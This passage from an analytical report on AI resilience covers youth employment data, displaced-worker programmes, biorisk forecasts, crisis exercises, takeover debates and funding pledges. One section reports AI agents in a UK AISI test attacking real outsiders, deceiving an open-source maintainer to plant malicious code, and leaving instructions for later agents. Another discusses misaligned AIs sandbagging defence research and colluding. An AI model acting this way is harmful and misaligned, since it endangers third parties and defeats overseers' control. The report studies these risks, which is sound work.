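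## Jobs and incomes: whether gradual adjustment is keeping up

Relying on gradual adjustment is most promising in employment, because a worker in a shrinking occupation often has years to find another job, while a website owner may have days to install a patch. People who recommend this approach often fail to separate three claims: AI has not yet caused a large disruption, any disruption would be gradual, and existing programmes could cope with a fast one. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other two.

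### Employment so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American figures, based on records from the payroll company ADP. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at the same set of firms and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4%.

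Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022 there are now 89, and there would be 110 if those jobs had kept pace, so the shortfall is

1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%.

The employment shortfall among young workers was 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers created the shortfall by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell.

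France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (2026), a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared permanent hires across occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

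In Canada, the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

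| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Employees aged 22–25 | Same age, less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Permanent hires aged 21–29 | Same age, least exposed jobs | Down 28.3%, against 7.5% |
| Mehdi and Frenette, Canada | All employees | Less exposed jobs | Growth at every level of exposure |

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Hiring responds much faster than total employment, because most people who will be working next year already have their jobs. The Canadian research also uses a wider definition of youth. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that Mehdi and Frenette found weaker growth among people aged 15 to 29 than among those aged 30 to 49, but the younger group includes school pupils with weekend jobs. Royer and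 Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers do the office work that AI does best, so something else must explain most of their difficulty finding work. A general slump could also hide a smaller AI effect among graduates.

### How much of the gap AI caused

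None of these studies shows what would have happened without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive, and they report several results that weaken the case against AI.

Occupations more exposed to AI have a higher share of graduates, who may have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halved the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. That adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because AI is good at textbook knowledge, so education may be part of how AI affects jobs.

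Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, in a decline that has continued for more than three years and is hard to explain as a return to normal.

The size of the gap is less certain for the country as a whole. Large firms are overrepresented among ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

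Remote work is the main rival explanation, since employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. Once they accounted for remote work, the apparent effect of AI largely disappeared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the ADP data, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on job advertisements and online professional profiles.

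The best evidence that AI has had some effect is the pattern of job losses among young workers. Their employment fell in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew in jobs where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern, so AI probably explains part of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

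Pay has changed less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between exposed and unexposed jobs, but their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Research cited by Wyonch (2026) found that in Britain the extra pay workers earn for AI-exposed tasks fell by 12% between 2017 and 2024, though most of that period came before ChatGPT.

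Layoff counts leave out people who never get a first job, but their losses can last. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than they otherwise would have, and took ten years to catch up.

### Whether slow adoption gives workers time

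Wyonch notes that actual automation rarely matches the potential for it. An employer has to reorganise the work, check the results and decide who answers for mistakes. If that takes a decade, workers can retire, retrain or move in the meantime.

Adoption figures give this argument some support. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with 20 or more staff used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains. The French adoption rate is not directly comparable with the US business figure, which includes very small businesses.

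But use is growing quickly. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI rose from 17% to 30% in the ten months to July 2025. It reached 35.9% for the year to March 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*.

How fast is too fast depends largely on how many people leave an occupation each year anyway. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and AI removes 20,000 of the jobs, in equal steps. Employers first stop replacing people who leave, and lay people off only if that isn't enough. With invented rates of leaving, the total layoffs are:

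| Time over which the jobs disappear | If 8% leave each year | If 5% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 4,800 | 10,500 |
| 1 year | 12,000 | 15,000 |

In the ten-year case with 8% leaving, employers hire 6,000 people in the first year instead of 8,000. Nobody loses a job, so the reduction affects only people trying to get hired. The American and French data show a similar pattern. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also found that adjustment to AI had come mainly through hiring and entry.

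The second column matters because workers stay in their jobs when new ones are scarce. People in both France and the United States are already leaving jobs less often than in 2022, so employers can cut fewer posts without layoffs. A weak job market therefore reduces the time to adjust that slow adoption is supposed to provide.

The argument for gradual adjustment could also fail for several other reasons. Employers can stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work. Gizmodo reports that the chairman of the accounting firm PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people and gave AI as the reason. An AI agent that uses a company's existing software, as an employee does, would require less reorganisation than earlier tools. In a recession, firms that had put off job cuts might all make them at the same time.

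Employers' forecasts are inconclusive. The French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed expect AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. In a euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth. Growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, so their optimism is weak evidence about firms that adopt it to cut costs.

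### Which workers could move

Many of the workers most exposed to AI are fairly well placed to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores workers' capacity to adapt in 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce. The score reflects their savings, their age, the density of the local job market and how well their skills transfer to other work. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt.

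About 6.1 million other workers are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that about 86% of this group are women, many of them in clerical work, and that these workers are more common in smaller cities and college towns. A receptionist in a town with few employers might have to move as well as retrain. Aid for these workers would cost less than aid for everyone in an exposed job, and would be more likely to reach people who need it.

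The scores are more useful for a slow change than for a fast one. An accountant who loses a job can become a financial analyst, but if AI displaces workers in both occupations at once, they compete for the remaining jobs. The scores also describe occupations, so they can miss the vulnerability of a young person with no savings in a well-paid field. And they cover people who already have jobs, while most of the harm so far seems to have been to people looking for their first job.

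### What retraining and wage insurance have achieved

Economists have tested the usual programmes for displaced workers fairly thoroughly, mostly on people who lost jobs to trade or ordinary business closures. The results depend heavily on the kind of help offered.

Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) examined Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that combined retraining with longer unemployment benefits. Some of the officials who decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified were more lenient than others, so similar workers got different decisions partly by luck. Those who qualified earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but the yearly gain had vanished by the end of the decade. If it vanished because the workers' new skills lost value, retraining may help workers displaced by AI for even less time, because AI keeps improving.

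General training vouchers have done much less to raise earnings than programmes that screen applicants and train them for specific jobs in demand locally. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Fortson and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the main US job-centre programmes. Personal help from staff raised earnings, but adding money for training had produced no further gain after 30 months. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of the job-specific programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). These programmes raised the earnings of low-wage workers by more than a tenth, and in some cases by about a third. They are hard to expand quickly because they need employers with vacancies and turn many applicants away.

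Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. The American version covered trade-displaced workers aged 50 or over, so Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, could compare people just above and below that age. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. This is encouraging for a clerk who has to accept a lower salary, but wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find work.

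Trade Adjustment Assistance lost its authority to accept new groups of workers in July 2022. Even before then, it covered only jobs lost to trade, so workers displaced by AI and graduates who had never been hired would not have qualified. Mahboubi and Zhang (2026) cite consistent evidence that programmes combining study with work experience help graduates move into employment. They also report that six in ten small Canadian businesses recruit through personal contacts, while three in four young people search online job boards. Connecting these businesses with young jobseekers would cost little, but it would not replace vacancies that AI has removed.

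The pandemic is the best precedent for a fast shock. US unemployment rose above 14% in April 2020, yet the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts government aid, fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 9.1% in 2020. Congress achieved this mainly with emergency payments, because ordinary unemployment insurance would have replaced far less income and left out many workers. So a rich government can protect incomes within months if it is willing to pay, even when it has few good ways to find people new work. But most people laid off in 2020 could expect their kind of job to return, and a government replacing wages lost to AI might have to pay for years.

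The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, expects AI to help more workers than it displaces if employers and governments act early (SCSP, 2026). In its task force's preliminary findings, it argues that "waiting for a perfect picture is itself a choice" and calls for training pipelines and data systems now. Better data would be especially useful because total unemployment reacts late. A rise in layoffs in exposed occupations would show sooner that employers could no longer cut jobs just by leaving posts empty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no such rise in the ADP data, but they cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Payroll records can reveal a change within about two months. Congress could make better use of that early warning if it had already decided what level of layoffs would start emergency payments and who would receive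 them.

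## Scenarios, exercises and expert forecasts of harder cases

Payroll records can give early warning of layoffs, but nobody has comparable data for an AI-assisted epidemic, for several emergencies at once, or for AI systems that work against the people responsible for them. Researchers study these cases by asking experts to estimate probabilities, rehearsing emergencies with officials and writing detailed scenarios.

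### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with unusually accurate records. Its paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives their estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The table shows the median expert's answers and the ten-year chance each implies if the yearly risk stays constant.

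| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No major advance in AI | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same AI, with compulsory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on models that companies control | 0.4% | 4% |

The median expert therefore thought that two fairly cheap safeguards could remove more than 90% of the added risk. This is among the most encouraging estimates for modest defences. But one requires companies to keep the dangerous models on their own computers, which is hard to guarantee when open-weight models trail the most advanced models by only months.

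Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025. They were wrong by five years or more on a question that researchers could check, so their forecasts on questions that researchers can't check should be treated with caution. The error doesn't show whether the 1.5% estimate is too high or too low. The trials with novices suggest that AI gives less practical help than its good test scores imply, but they used models that are now out of date.

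Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which of the three rates is right, since that outcome would be 97% likely at the lowest rate and still 86% likely at the highest.

### Several emergencies at once

Defences that work well separately can fail together. Suppose DNA screening, early detection and a vaccine each fail to stop a biological attack one time in five. If the failures are independent, 0.8% of attacks succeed. If there is also a 10% chance that the attacker can hack both screening and detection, leaving only the vaccine, 2.7% succeed (0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.2), more than three times as many.

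Simultaneous emergencies also require the same people. A hospital can switch to paper records during a cyberattack if it has enough nurses, but many of them may be ill if there is also an epidemic.

Tabletop exercises, in which players talk through an invented crisis, can reveal such shared weaknesses. In June 2024 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, gathered more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a four-hour exercise about a security incident in an AI system. After a second exercise that September, it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which explains what companies should tell the government and one another during an incident. Sharing is voluntary, so the playbook helps most with companies that already want to cooperate.

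*Infinite Potential: Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which players acted as senior American security officials during a series of damaging cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controlled. The right response depended on whether a foreign state, criminals or the AI itself was responsible, and the players could not tell at first. A government that lacks people who can find out quickly who is behind an attack might retaliate against the wrong country.

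*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Racing between the teams made the situation more dangerous. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

Exercises like these can't show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers decide what the AI can do and the players have nothing real to lose. They are better at finding practical gaps, such as an official who has no authority to disconnect a data centre. Agreement between a game and a written scenario is also weak evidence if games were used to write the scenario, as they were for *AI 2027*, the best-known one.

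### AI agents that targeted real people

In July 2026, AI agents targeted real people and organisations on the internet during a routine hacking test at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving its maintainer.

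Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21%). The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 runs with that model (3%). The other five models did nothing similar in 44 runs.

Ordinary precautions prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it judged that several attempts had failed only narrowly. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

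The incident is better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often they would do it. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Mistakes in some instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But the agent also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

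No agent tried to break out of the institute's secure environment, the agents were pursuing the goal people had given them, and the staff could still shut them all down. The staff had lost control of the agents' methods for a few days, which is far from losing control of the agents altogether.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 treated its targets as real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked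 less but mentioned more often that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour outside a test harder to predict.

One agent had also left messages online offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. A defender who blocks one agent and then stops looking could therefore miss the next one.

### What resilience is worth if people lose control

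Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed experts about human resilience in early 2026. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) reports that 82% of 386 experts expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Asked how resilient people would be to a change of that size, 45% expected little or no resilience, while about half expected people to be somewhat or very resilient. Many wanted governments and other institutions to lead the preparation because they thought individual resilience would not be enough.

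The percentages describe only the people who answered, because the respondents were not a random sample of experts. Some questions were also vague. For example, 56% thought AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That wording would cover both a navigation app influencing a driver and an AI commander controlling an army.

Krueger objected to the survey because its questions seemed to assume that humans would continue to exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years if nothing changes, after which humanity could lose power either suddenly, to a rogue system, or gradually. In either case, he writes, other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

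That is true if humanity goes extinct, but people have to choose defences before they know whether it will. Suppose the chance of extinction is 60%, an invented figure consistent with Krueger's view that extinction could be more likely than not. A backup generator that is useful only if people survive would keep 40% of its expected value, and may still be worth buying. The objection is much stronger against relying on resilience alone, because remedies work only if people survive and are still in charge.

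*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, explains why ordinary defences might not prevent that outcome. The project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, expects AI to begin improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would then offer little protection, because the important early users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies already use their own newest models, and no regulator makes them wait.

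Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI through audits, monitoring and limited access, much as companies protect themselves from phishing. The AI Futures Project agrees that this can work while AI is close to human ability. It thinks defending against a far more capable AI is more like espionage, where an agency also has to make sure that its own staff are loyal. Unlike an email filter, a misaligned AI system in charge of security might deliberately work against its owner.

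The two groups also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the risk is zero. The AI Futures Project responds that in early March 2020 some people still considered a global Covid-19 pandemic too speculative to act on, though it admits that other scares came to nothing. Even so, uncertainty about whether a danger is real is a poor reason to ignore it, particularly when some precautions take few resources.

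The evidence so far partly supports each side. AI capabilities have advanced faster than the normal-technology view suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has out-persuaded elite debaters, but the experiment measured policy opinions and charitable donations, so it only nearly contradicts that prediction. Total employment has responded slowly, which fits their view better. Neither result shows whether people could control AI far more capable than today's.

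Some forms of resilience could help prevent a loss of control. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, recommends human backups, AI-free zones, warning systems and regular drills. Off switches depend on the backups, because people will hesitate to turn off an AI system if that also stops a city's water supply. A water company that can run by hand for a month can turn its AI system off, provided somebody notices the danger before the system can resist.

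### Whether defences would improve as well

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending in which a misaligned AI system takes over much of the economy and, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that humanity would be harder to defeat. He points out that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are. He says a world that can cure ageing by 2029 should also be able to install sensors and air filters.

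Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission of airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected might cut it threefold, and strengthening the respiratory immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), within his overall range of 10 to 20. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others. An 18-fold cut would bring that below one and the outbreak would die out, but a tenfold cut would leave it at 1.5 and measles would keep spreading.

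Incomplete adoption would greatly weaken this protection. If each measure affected only 60% of the occasions when people infect one another, together they would reduce transmission less than fourfold. That could still stop a disease like the original strain of Covid-19, with about three new infections per case, but not measles or a pathogen designed to be equally contagious.

In cybersecurity, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because software developers with good enough AI would find every flaw before releasing a program. Mozilla's experience with Firefox fits this expectation better than the backlog in open-source projects does. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that serves their interests and checks what they read. The alerts that cut a chatbot's influence by 78% were a simple version of this, though the chatbot was far from superhuman.

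Buterin thinks these defences would not have to defeat the hostile AI outright, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He sets three conditions: the AI must not run physical security everywhere, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or control information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that those conditions would hold. He objects in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) that nobody in the scenario learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone, so people's personal AI defenders would be unreliable too. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Abram Demski noted that the defensive technology would come from AI and that the best AI systems would be allied with one another, so they could simply fail to invent whatever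 might stop them, or produce poor versions of it.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, replied that an AI holding back in this way might get caught. Its developers could ask human experts for their best ideas and become suspicious if the AI had missed an obvious one. Kokotajlo thinks the evidence would rarely be clear enough for a company's staff to agree that the AI was hostile. An AI could also fund many impressive defences while neglecting the few that mattered.

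They also disagreed about how much a head start matters. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, while Davidson thinks six months is short compared with the years it takes to build physical infrastructure. Both could be right, depending on what the hostile system still has to do. In the AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, and six months is a third of that time. A six-month lead would matter less if the hostile system also had to build factories before it could do without people.

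| Assumption | Defence is more likely to work if | Defence is more likely to fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Taking over requires years of construction | A few months of better planning is enough |
| Access | Several developers stay close to the frontier | One developer gets far ahead, or the leaders merge |
| Loyalty | At least one of the strongest systems reliably helps people | All the strongest systems are misaligned and cooperate |
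| Detection | People can tell when an AI is holding back | The AI can hide it or explain it away |

Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during the fastest progress. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind, so access currently favours Buterin's side. The gap could widen quickly once AI does most of the research. Kokotajlo also expects that making an AI system trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

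Wide access to AI helps prevent one system from dominating all the others, but it also gives hospitals less time to prepare before criminals get a dangerous tool, a drawback that Buterin's argument partly leaves out. A government has a reason to spread capable AI if it most fears a takeover, and to restrict it if it most fears an engineered epidemic. Checked access through monitored data centres might serve both aims better than either open release or secrecy.

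Loyalty may be the most important assumption, because more access does not help if every available system is misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expects several such systems to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. The exchange shows what each forecast depends on, but it cannot settle which is right because nobody has evidence on how real superintelligent systems would behave. Kokotajlo and Buterin agree that slower progress would leave more room for defence.

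### The proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed a way to slow down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents what it calls Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors describe it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism:

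1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.
4. They agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. Companies can train and sell models below the ceiling.

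The ceiling on AI capability would rise quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Very large numbers of these AI systems would spend the following years researching how to make stronger ones safe. Because they might be misaligned themselves, they would work in sealed data centres, monitored by people and by AI systems from other companies and countries. Around 2040, once researchers were confident they had succeeded, governments would give trusted AI control over the gravest decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, before anyone built superintelligence.

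The delay would also help ordinary adaptation. If replacing old equipment takes hospitals three years on average, as assumed earlier, about 96% of them would finish within ten years. But for most of that time they would face AI much stronger than today's. Protection from misuse would come largely from running the AI in monitored data centres, where operators could refuse to serve criminals.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade. Arms control agreements tend to break down. A country could secretly use the missing 1.5% of chips to develop a military AI, which by the plan's estimate would take more than ten years to become decisive. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so a dangerous model might eventually need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Toner makes this last point against permanent restrictions, and the plan's deadline takes it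 into account.

The most detailed criticism concerns what happens if the deal collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software while the supply of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The paper estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast, so it would be about 25 times (5²) as fast by 2033 and 625 times (5⁴) as fast by 2040. A process that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

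Plan A tries to deter cheating by placing American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, where the United States could. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. A government that destroyed the other's data centres would risk losing its own, along with much of an economy that had come to depend on them. If it hesitated for a few days, it might act too late. Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting software improve slowly, but admits that this could produce AI whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

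Even with perfect inspection, the United States and China would still have to agree on terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be attracted by access and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan describes how governments would see what everyone was doing, but has no real procedure for deciding what to allow.

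Others reject the plan's pace. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that people working with AI would reach the right answers about alignment. He prefers a full shutdown, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty for such a halt, which would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. It acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would suffer. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, also quoted by Mowshowitz, finds the premise of near-omnipotent AI implausible. People who share his view would think Plan A imposes large burdens to prevent a danger that does not exist.

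A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If a plan needs ten independent steps to go well and each has, say, an 80% chance, all ten succeed only about 11% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the problem applies to both *AI 2027* and Plan A. The forecasters also have a mixed record on dates. Alexander credits them with foreseeing the rapid rise of AI coding agents in early 2026, but by January of that year Kokotajlo had pushed his timeline later, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

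A plan can be useful even if it is unlikely to be carried out in full. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks inspection and openness would help even if governments carried out the rest badly. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Governments could pay for that work now, before deciding whether they want a slowdown. Without it, they could not verify a slowdown in an emergency.

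## Money, staff and laws committed to preparation

Verification technology, hospital backups, disease detection and software repair all need money and staff, and whether present efforts are token depends partly on how much of each they have. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion, one of the largest commitments.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

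The pledge dates from October 2025, when OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced the company's new structure. It covers medical research and AI resilience. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, called the whole sum an "AI resilience" bet, but some of it will pay for work on diseases such as Alzheimer's. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, have written about the pledge without saying how the money will be divided. Zaremba says only that the foundation will spend it "in the years ahead".

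The sums reported so far are much smaller. Zaremba reported in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of the pledge (*Resilience in the age of AI*). The foundation had announced $100 million for life sciences in April and added more than $125 million for health data in September, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026).

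The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025, of which $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Spending then rose steeply. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported in early December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Those totals cover every programme, so only part of the money has gone to resilience.

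The foundation can at least change direction quickly. In March, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* listed three resilience priorities: children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. By June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Zaremba had added cybersecurity, with a focus on organisations that cannot afford to protect themselves.

The foundation also has far more wealth than it has promised to spend. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its OpenAI shares and rights to shares at $167 billion at the end of 2025. American private foundations must generally distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. At that rate the OpenAI Foundation would give away over $8 billion a year, but it is not legally a private foundation.

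Holding so much of one company's stock weakens an emergency fund, because an accident that destroyed confidence in AI companies would also shrink the money available for recovery. The foundation could reduce this risk by selling some shares early and setting the cash aside.

### Other programmes, and what the totals can show

In September 2026, OpenAI separately committed $1 billion to give water utilities, electricity companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, along with training and technical help (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). OpenAI wants them to use all of this support within six months, which is appropriate because the threat may arrive that soon.

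Because OpenAI sets the price of its own models, $1 billion is a poor measure of what the help costs the company or is worth to a water utility. Even if all of it went to the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, and none to the other recipients on the list, each would get $20,000 worth of help, far less than an engineer's salary.

Other programmes are smaller. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* describes $10 million in credits for security firms and researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, has just over $10 million for safety research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders.

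| Programme | Pledged | Awarded or paid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $25 billion for two of them | $41 million awarded in 2025; $1 billion approved in 2026, several hundred million paid | Health, jobs, communities and AI resilience |
| Of which AI resilience | No separate figure | Over $130 million nearly final in June 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
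| OpenAI's Daybreak commitment | $1 billion | To be used by about March 2027 | AI tools and training for essential services |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | No figure given | Research and evaluation |
| Alignment Project | £15 million at launch | No figure given | Research on controlling AI |

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together reported nearly $300 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centres, though Amazon's share also includes warehouses. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion in approved grants is about 0.3% of that total.

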